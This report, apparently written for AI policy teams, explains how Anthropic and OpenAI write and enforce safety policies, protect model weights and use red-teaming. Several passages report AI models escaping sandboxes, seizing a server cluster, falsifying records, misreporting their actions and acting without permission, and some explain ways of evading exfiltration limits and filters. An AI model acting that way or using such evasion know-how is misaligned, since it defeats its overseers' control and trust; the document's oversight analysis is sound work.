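Part of tracking is record-keeping, which Anthropic assigns to its program manager. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that a report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but does not judge whether its conclusions were correct.

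### Questions for a draft

A reviewer can test a draft rule by asking which threat it addresses, whether anyone can check compliance, how much time and money it would take, who may grant an exception, and what happens if someone breaks it.

The vague version reads: "We monitor our most capable models for concerning behaviour and respond promptly."

The precise version reads: "To catch models that attack or escape from the systems around them, monitoring must be on in every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they pause the activity. Only the head of safety may grant an exception, in writing, for at most seven days, with a copy to the board's safety committee. Anyone who finds an unmonitored run stops it and reports it the same day."

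| Question | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat? | Unclear: "concerning" could cover a rude answer or a break-in | Models that attack or escape |
| Can anyone check? | No: any monitoring counts, and "promptly" sets no limit | Yes: compare the list of runs with the monitoring logs, and the time of each alert with the time of the pause |
| What does it cost? | Nobody can estimate it | Roughly 20% of the computing power spent running the monitored models, plus the lost time of paused runs |
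| Who may grant an exception? | In effect anyone, since an exception looks the same as normal practice | The head of safety, for a week |
| What if someone breaks it? | Nothing | The run stops and somebody has to report it |

The monitoring duty and the 30-minute limit in the precise version, along with the cost estimate, come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's announcement contains no exception or duty to report, so those two parts are invented. Even a fairly precise public rule can therefore leave two of the five questions open, though OpenAI may have answered them internally.

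OpenAI's history shows how a company can satisfy a vague rule and still leave gaps in its monitoring. Before July, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, including internal use of its frontier models, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It could truthfully have claimed to monitor its most capable models. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported OpenAI's admission that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

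Vague wording also draws outside criticism. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer than the old one but underspecified. The framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so AI Lab Watch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Exact rules also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy told testers to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold safety margin below each danger level. Anthropic dropped both figures in 2024 because new research had overtaken the methods and nobody could predict abilities well enough to justify an exact margin. Exact wording works well for actions a company controls, such as switching on a monitor, but badly for quantities that nobody can yet measure.

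### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO proposes changes to it, approves decisions to develop or release a model, checks major contracts against it and settles questions of interpretation. The RSO and the chief executive together make the final judgement on a Risk Report, including any plans to release or develop models that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two.

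The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on low marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require more approvals in that case.

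Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust more say over outside review. The trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. Without this veto, management could choose a friendly reviewer. The trust still cannot make Anthropic follow a reviewer's advice, and the board must consult it on changes to the policy but doesn't need its approval.

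Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the equivalent body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. That person can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

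| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Subject experts and internal reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who makes an ordinary decision? | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can stop or reverse it? | The board or the trust, by withholding approval, if the case rests largely on marginal risk | The board, by reversing it |
| Who changes the policy? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the RSO | The leadership, on the group's recommendation |

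A safety official at Anthropic shares the decision, while OpenAI's safety group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's board has written authority to reverse any decision made under the framework. Anthropic's directors presumably have similar authority over their chief executive under ordinary company law, but Anthropic's policy does not state it. Both boards depend on what management tells them, and reversing a decision after launch cannot undo harm a model has already caused.

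The last row of the table may matter most. Anthropic's executives need a board vote to rewrite their policy, while OpenAI's can rewrite theirs without one, though the board can step in later. OpenAI's framework also doesn't require a board vote for its leaders to lower safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. They would have to rigorously confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

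Less is public about the chain of authority at Google DeepMind. Its two safety councils review the lab's work and recommend safety measures. These recommendations most likely go to an executive of the lab or of Google, who can presumably reject them. Anthropic describes the lab's Frontier Safety Framework as broadly similar to its own early policy.

### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

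| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, built on AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds; a reasoned case replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard for insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
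| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold redefined |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More powers for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see the full Risk Report |

In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain ability, the company would apply the matching AI Safety Level, a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic defined the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones to define later.

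Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning this design. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

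The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists the two side by side for each threshold, and they can differ widely. For AI that automates research, it recommends that across the industry even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help towards a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. This separation makes clear what Anthropic is promising, but a casual reader could mistake the stronger industry recommendations for commitments. The rewrite also dropped an earlier promise to pause.

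In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress towards them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. A company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer, so these were easy goals to grade. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be a harder test. It has also promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it, and it must explain failures in the next Risk Report.

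Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's released models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported on. For each threat, it sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and list any safeguards that Anthropic changed or failed to maintain since the previous report. This gives readers more to dispute than older safety documents did, since those mostly described what a model could do.

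Readers outside the company see a redacted version. Since July, a revision has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction. The revision also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the complete text, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some details. A smaller group is less likely to leak the text, but it also includes fewer people who could object that the public version is misleading.

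### Why the wording of a threshold matters

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can ask for a review at other times. The definition of that threshold therefore largely determines when outsiders are certain to read the full report, and Anthropic has defined it three times in 2026.

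Version 3.1 specified that Anthropic meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in the output of its researchers. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output could easily produce a much smaller gain. Anthropic called the change a clarification in a note on its website, but wrote in the policy's changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

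The July revision dealt with another case. In an invented example, a chip shortage would have cut the year's gain to threefold, but AI systems doing research restored it to ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a year without its help. Under version 3.4 this does not cross the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

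Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress in such a year might continue at the old pace. The objection is that the shortage could end and progress might then leap to 81-fold within a year, in which case the formal trigger for outside review would have come late. But the definition also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so the company could act early if it saw the leap coming. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

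A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. This criterion is easier to picture, but a company would probably want outside scrutiny well before a model met it.

### OpenAI's framework and the Astra decision

OpenAI's framework has changed less often. Version 2, from April 2025, replaced the 2023 beta and defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

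Persuasion failed that test. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and planned to handle them through its rules on how its models behave and how customers may use those models. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

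When Astra's results came in, version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of models with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also stated that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical ability. The framework has no category for that finding, but it requires work on safeguards to begin when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI paused work that fell short of its stricter security requirements, restricted network access and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. Axios reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

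On 18 August, some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements, but much else remained paused. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on how strictly one reads the framework. OpenAI can argue that it specified stricter controls immediately, stopped whatever did not meet them, and had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. A stricter reader would say that the framework called for a stated Critical standard and that the promised update did not arrive in time. On that reading, OpenAI wrote the standard through a series of announcements while already working under it. The pause shows that the framework influenced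 decisions, but its wording left OpenAI a lot of room to decide what counted as compliance.

Between the warning and the designation on 1 September, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and, separately, take full control of a hardened operating system.

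The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether success on those two implied success on others. It chose the more cautious answer, although a "High" rating would have brought lighter requirements.

It then had to decide whether the safeguards were enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so filters and monitoring have to catch the rest. In a test modelled on the July incident, with both models' normal cyber safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's figures, and a model can behave better in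 a test than elsewhere.

The safeguards could also disrupt ordinary customers' work once the restricted release began on 3 September. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that they might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users could review the flagged action, but for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task would stop.

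### The rewrite and the use of safety cases

On 18 August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that is meant to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training as well as release. Version 2 mentions all of these, but most of its duties depend on what a model can do. In late September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the company cancelled it because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The decision showed the limits of Version 2's design, because a capability threshold alone would have missed these faults of behaviour.

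So far, the rewrite has led more visibly to new practices than to a new framework. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning and was still working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines do not cover release or internal use. They recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, a sensible response to METR's finding that some agents had falsified records in July. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions but is not required to.

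The main claim in a safety case for a model in training might be that the model cannot reach the live internet. Supporting claims would cover each barrier: a sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. The evidence for each claim would come from tests, such as OpenAI's exercises in which teams of its strongest models try to get out. Reviewers would then look for gaps, such as a service that several barriers share.

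A flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, caused the isolation failure of 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control that can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order to stop.

The incident suggests a strength and a weakness of safety cases. A written claim that the model cannot reach the internet gives reviewers something specific to test, and one counterexample refutes it. But the people who write the safety case can only defend against routes they have thought of, and in a lab they usually work for the company that wants the training run. Anthropic recognises the same problem in its own policy, where it now asks developers for "a strong argument" instead of listing controls. Companies may disagree about what counts as strong, so Anthropic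 would ultimately prefer third parties to judge.

### Reporting a breach

Staff may notice a broken rule long before an outside reviewer does. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its internal policy on reporting RSP breaches and protecting those who report them, and published the new text on 24 March. According to Anthropic's summary, the revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people who have doubts but do not want to accuse a colleague.

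Under version 3.4 of the RSP, an employee can report anonymously or by name and can choose among recipients including the RSO and an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary that includes reports Anthropic could not substantiate, so managers cannot keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. Anthropic also says that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, will not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

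The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee cannot use it to report a threshold they think is too high or a launch they think is reckless but within the rules. The 2026 rewrite narrowed the channel further in practice, because missing a Roadmap goal does not break a commitment. An anonymous reporter may also be easy to identify when only a few people know the facts. Anthropic must tell the board about a confirmed breach with serious safety consequences but only "may" tell the public, so outsiders cannot infer from silence that no breaches occurred.

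Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise a concern about a violation or about how the company applies the rules, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. This access makes the reporting channel more useful, because employees need to know what the company found and promised to spot a breach.

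## What does a policy team do about information security?

Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the lab's own servers, so they can't stop someone from misusing a stolen copy of the model weights. The copy may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this with further training. Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that removing safeguards this way was probably easy.

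A thief also needs fairly little equipment to run a stolen model. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit into the memory of 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, which a small company could rent. The loss is permanent because the lab can't recall a copy, whereas it can repair a faulty filter within hours.

A model can be stolen before it is released, so security rules have to take effect earlier than most others. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could go on training a dangerous model before its protections against misuse were ready, as long as customers couldn't use it. But if a model needed the stronger security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company promised to pause training any equally capable model.

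### Who decides how much security is enough

Security engineers can build stronger or weaker defences, but somebody has to decide which attackers the lab must be able to keep out, and that depends on the threat model. If the worry is that a terrorist group could use the model to make a weapon, the lab has to stop terrorist groups and the criminals who might sell it to them. Stopping a rival government's hackers is much harder, but the lab has to do it if the worry is that the government could use the model to speed up its own AI research.

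The policy team writes down this decision as a standard and argues for the money and staff to meet it. The engineers then choose the locks, networks and software. Afterwards, the policy team collects evidence that the defences meet the standard and presents it to the executives who decide. Under the 2025 policy, this evidence went into a Safeguards Report, which had to be renewed at least once a year.

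Executives have reasons to resist stricter security. Anthropic expected its stronger standard to have roughly 5–10% of all employees doing security and related work. In a company of 1,000, that is 50 to 100 people who are not building products. The rest work more slowly, because researchers have to wait for permission to open files they used to open freely.

Strict security requirements are hardest on small labs. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies on their frontier safety policies and says these companies increasingly ask whether the proposed levels of security are commercially viable. In a conference talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), he described the problem facing a company with fewer than 30 employees that might have to halt its research and move everyone to security.

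Painter also explained how a written rule helps the people arguing for security. Without one, he said, executives tend to see model development as essential to the company and security as nice to have. When a rule ties a capability threshold to a security standard, they can see that weak security could one day delay their next model. He has seen companies hire more security staff as a result. METR helped invent this kind of rule, so it has an interest in the rule's success, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require executives to care about catastrophes.

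Checking is the weakest part of a policy team's security work. Policy staff can confirm that a review took place, but few could tell a good network design from a bad one. Anthropic's 2025 standard therefore called for plans that included independent checks of the threat model, spot checks of whether controls worked, and regular break-in attempts by well-known outside experts. The findings were to go to management, who could still ignore a bad result but would find it harder to justify doing so.

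### RAND's five levels

Most of these standards are based on a scale from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
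| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Levels 1 and 2 resemble ordinary commercial practice. The hard choice for a policy team is between levels 3 and 4, where the assumed attacker changes from a criminal group to a government. Painter noted that experts disagree about whether a company can keep a determined government out or only delay it. RAND considered level 5 unachievable at the time.

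Defining security levels by the kind of attacker they should stop lets a lab change its methods without rewriting its rules, but it also makes the levels hard to verify. A lab with no known thefts may have strong defences, may not have attracted a serious attempt, or may have failed to detect one.

### Where the labs say they stand

In mid-May 2025 Anthropic said all its models needed only its ASL-2 security standard. That standard aims to stop most opportunistic attackers, which puts it near RAND's level 2. Later that month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, many insiders, and state hackers who use known techniques against many targets.

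The ASL-3 security standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with the skill and backing of a state. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning makes sense for biological weapons, since a state with a weapons programme has its own experts, but less sense for a state that wants the model in order to catch up in AI.

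Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels directly. It recommends level 2 for several dangerous abilities and level 4 for AI that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models, and an outsider can't tell from them which level the lab has reached.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a broader claim, describing its security programme as "designed to protect against a wide range of threat actors", from insiders to nation states, in a statement that appears in The Western Journal's *FBI Says Saudi OpenAI Employee Bugged Company to Spy on Top Executives* (2026). OpenAI did not specify in the statement which of those attackers the programme would probably stop, which is what RAND's scale measures.

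The labs wrote all of these descriptions themselves. Something like an outside test took place in September 2026, when three researchers at the security firm Hacktron, helped by a rival's model, Claude Opus 5, combined two flaws to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees. They then reached an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). A lab would normally guard its model weights more closely than its code, but three people with a commercial model are a much smaller force than the state agencies OpenAI mentions.

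This also suggests that the groups each RAND level protects against will change over time. The scale describes attackers partly by how many skilled people they have and how long they can work, and AI models can now do some of that work. A team that chose level 3 in 2024 to keep out criminal groups may need stronger defences against the same groups in 2026.

### The main protections

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which already existed.

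The first measure is to limit direct access to a model's weights. Most researchers need to run a model, test it and change its training, and good tools let them do this without handling the weights. Anthropic planned to remove all permanent high-level access and grant temporary access instead, with only the permissions each task required.

Anthropic's outline required anyone who needed access to have a physical security key, a written justification and another employee's approval, so a lone thief would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. The control weakens when approvals become routine, because someone who gets twenty requests a day soon stops reading them.

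Isolation limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. Anthropic's 2025 policy gives the example of storing weights on a single-purpose network cut off from everything else. A model serving thousands of customers can't be isolated that thoroughly, because its answers have to reach them. Isolation can also fail in ways its designers overlooked, as OpenAI's sandbox did in July and again in September 2026.

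An insider-risk programme deals with threats from people who have legitimate access. Anthropic planned to divide sensitive information into compartments, so that no single employee could reveal all of it, and to encourage staff to report worries about colleagues. It also planned to plant fake model weights. Nobody has a proper reason to open these, so opening them is a sign of wrongdoing. The outline also included regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices.

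These controls are mostly designed for human insiders, but a lab that gives AI agents more of its research work also has to give them some access. The second person's approval then matters even more, because an agent can write a plausible request as easily as an employee can.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The remaining protection is a limit on how fast data can leave the lab, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (a trillion bytes). If the lab lets only one megabyte (a million bytes) leave each second, copying the model out takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 116 days.

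| Speed of outgoing data | Full model (1 terabyte) | Compressed to half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 58 days |

The first row is roughly the speed of a fast office connection. A theft at that speed can begin after staff go home and finish before they return. With the limit in place, the security team has days or months to notice a theft. Anthropic introduced an early form of this limit when it activated ASL-3.

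A thief can get around this by storing each parameter less precisely, as the right-hand column shows. This halves the file size and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

Customer traffic also makes it hard to prevent theft by capping how much data leaves the lab. If 100,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 400 bytes of text a second, the lab has to let out 40 megabytes a second, enough to carry away the whole model in about seven hours. A cap on total traffic would therefore have to be too high to give much protection. The lab can cap each machine separately, but a thief who controls 40 machines can send a different piece of the model from each. So the lab also needs to check what the traffic contains, though a thief can defeat that check by encrypting or disguising the data.

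The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, an authorized administrator from raising the limit, or an intruder from using the model where it is. It also doesn't protect small secrets. At one megabyte per second, it would take only ten seconds to send out ten megabytes of notes on how to train the model, and a rival with enough computing power might prefer the notes to the model.

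Most importantly, the limit only gives staff time to respond. Twelve days of delay don't help if the staff on call let the activity continue after the first alert, as OpenAI's did in June 2026.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a foreign state's influence. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

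Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if that person has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or can ask for temporary access. Skill is not part of the definition, so a brilliant hacker in the sales department without such access is a basic insider. After the change, the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic's reasons, given in the policy's changelog, rest on the two threat models behind ASL-3. One was that a model might help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depends on many people having an unguarded model, which they would more likely get through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who could steal the model did not significantly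 affect the risk. The other was that AI systems might sabotage the lab's own research, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about sabotage is sound, within limits. The argument about novices is weaker, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it could do nothing about such a leak. The small number of employees makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic also did not publish the number, so a reader can't tell whether the exclusion covers a dozen people or most of the research staff.

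The timing also invites suspicion. To outsiders, a late change looks as if the company found it couldn't meet the standard and changed it instead of improving its defences. RAND places insider threats at level 3, so after the change Anthropic's ASL-3 covered less than the RAND level it resembles.

In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change, published a marked-up copy and stated exactly whom it no longer claimed to stop. A lab with a vaguer standard could have had the same gap without anybody noticing. Anthropic may also have judged, correctly, that no company of its kind could yet stop a trusted engineer, in which case it had previously promised something it couldn't deliver. It still promised strong controls against basic insiders and further work on the others. But it presented the change as a minor revision to a footnote, which understated the importance of a decision about who could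 steal the model.

### The alleged spy at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since 2025. The criminal complaint accuses him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*, citing the FBI's account, reported that OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and with its contents encrypted.

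The complaint alleges that Alfozan had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives were. It also alleges that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife, which shared identifiers with his own, to ask how to build, hide and remotely listen to such a recorder. Security cameras allegedly showed him looking behind the television on 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device. Security staff reportedly found a second recorder in his bag at about the same time.

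Prosecutors later said he had opened a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs" and asked an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and Humain, a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relayed a Fortune report. They also said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project.

The engineer faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* pointed out that the complaint does not allege spying. Prosecutors still call the case a national security concern and say more serious charges may follow. They suggested that he might have wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both.

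On 19 October, federal judge Alex Tse refused bail because he found a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. Prosecutors had pointed to a one-way ticket to Riyadh. The defence replied that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview on 6 November, the same day as his next hearing. The judge ruled only on whether Alfozan would return to court, not on whether he planted the device. At that stage, prosecutors had not taken the case to a grand jury and Alfozan had not entered a plea.

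OpenAI says it has no indication that he "inappropriately" accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. That wording leaves open what he could properly access in his job. The company fired him and says it used its own models to analyse the device and identify who had planted it.

If the allegations are true, most of the protections for model weights were irrelevant. Recording a meeting requires no access to the weights, and the recording is small enough to pass under any limit on outgoing data. Executives in that room discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments, and a thief could also learn from such discussions where the defences are weak. The relevant controls are sweeps for listening devices and an insider-risk programme. The room searches before 28 September might have served as a warning, but engineers look up meeting rooms every day, and a system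 that flagged each search would overwhelm its operators with alerts.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. The verdicts listed in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* include a conviction for acting as an agent of a foreign government. His conviction shows that a foreign government can find willing help inside an American technology company, though it has no bearing on whether Alfozan is guilty.

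*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) summarizes an article by James Ball (not OpenAI's Dean Ball) in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. The article, *OpenAI's spy shows it needs to grow up, fast*, argues that frontier AI companies need to shed their startup culture. Its headline treats the spying as settled, though prosecutors had not charged it, but the argument doesn't depend on Alfozan's guilt. Startups move quickly partly because staff trust one another and can see most things, but this also lets one dishonest employee learn a great deal.

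But openness also helps safety. Tighter limits on who can see what would make it harder for staff to connect scattered warning signs, which OpenAI already failed to do before the Hugging Face attack. A policy team that follows Ball's advice should probably restrict access to weights, executive meetings and unreleased training methods first, and keep test results and incident reports open to as many employees as possible.

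### Can secrecy hide bad conduct?

A lab can have good security reasons to withhold information, but withholding it can also spare the lab embarrassment. Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack* summarises the complaint that OpenAI did not report that theft to the authorities. A company that decides alone which breaches to disclose will be tempted to keep quiet about the worst ones.

OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident that came after the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of Astra and other agents took control of an entire cluster of its research servers. According to Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, the company gave little explanation and did not let the outside investigators examine the event, though Obsolete opposes building such systems at all. OpenAI may have had a sound reason to keep people out of a damaged network, but outsiders can't tell whether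 it did or whether it wanted to avoid a bad report.

Insider-risk programmes raise the same problem within the company. Software that detects an employee gathering documents for a foreign government will also detect one gathering evidence that managers broke a safety rule. A lab can reduce the conflict by keeping its channel for safety complaints away from the security staff who investigate leaks.

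The labs reply that a full account of their defences would help attackers. Anthropic gave this reason for publishing only a high-level description of its ASL-3 controls. A lab can also show sensitive material to a few outsiders under a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's current policy, for example, lets outside reviewers read more of a Risk Report than the company publishes.

That reply justifies withholding network layouts, settings and unpatched flaws, but not everything else. An attacker would gain little from knowing what share of employees can request access to the weights, when outsiders last tried to break in, whether they succeeded, or whether a past intruder reached a model. Those facts would let the public judge Anthropic's insider exclusion or OpenAI's claim about nation states. No lab has much reason to publish them first, because bad figures look worse than a rival's silence,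 and that is one argument for requiring disclosure by law.

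## How does external red-teaming work?

A lab can let outsiders attack its defences without describing them in public. OpenAI has used external red-teaming for its main launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

Early campaigns relied heavily on people typing requests by hand. Testers of DALL-E got round a filter on sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. By 2026, software could do much of the attacking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using four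 kinds of automated attack.

### From choosing a risk to publishing a result

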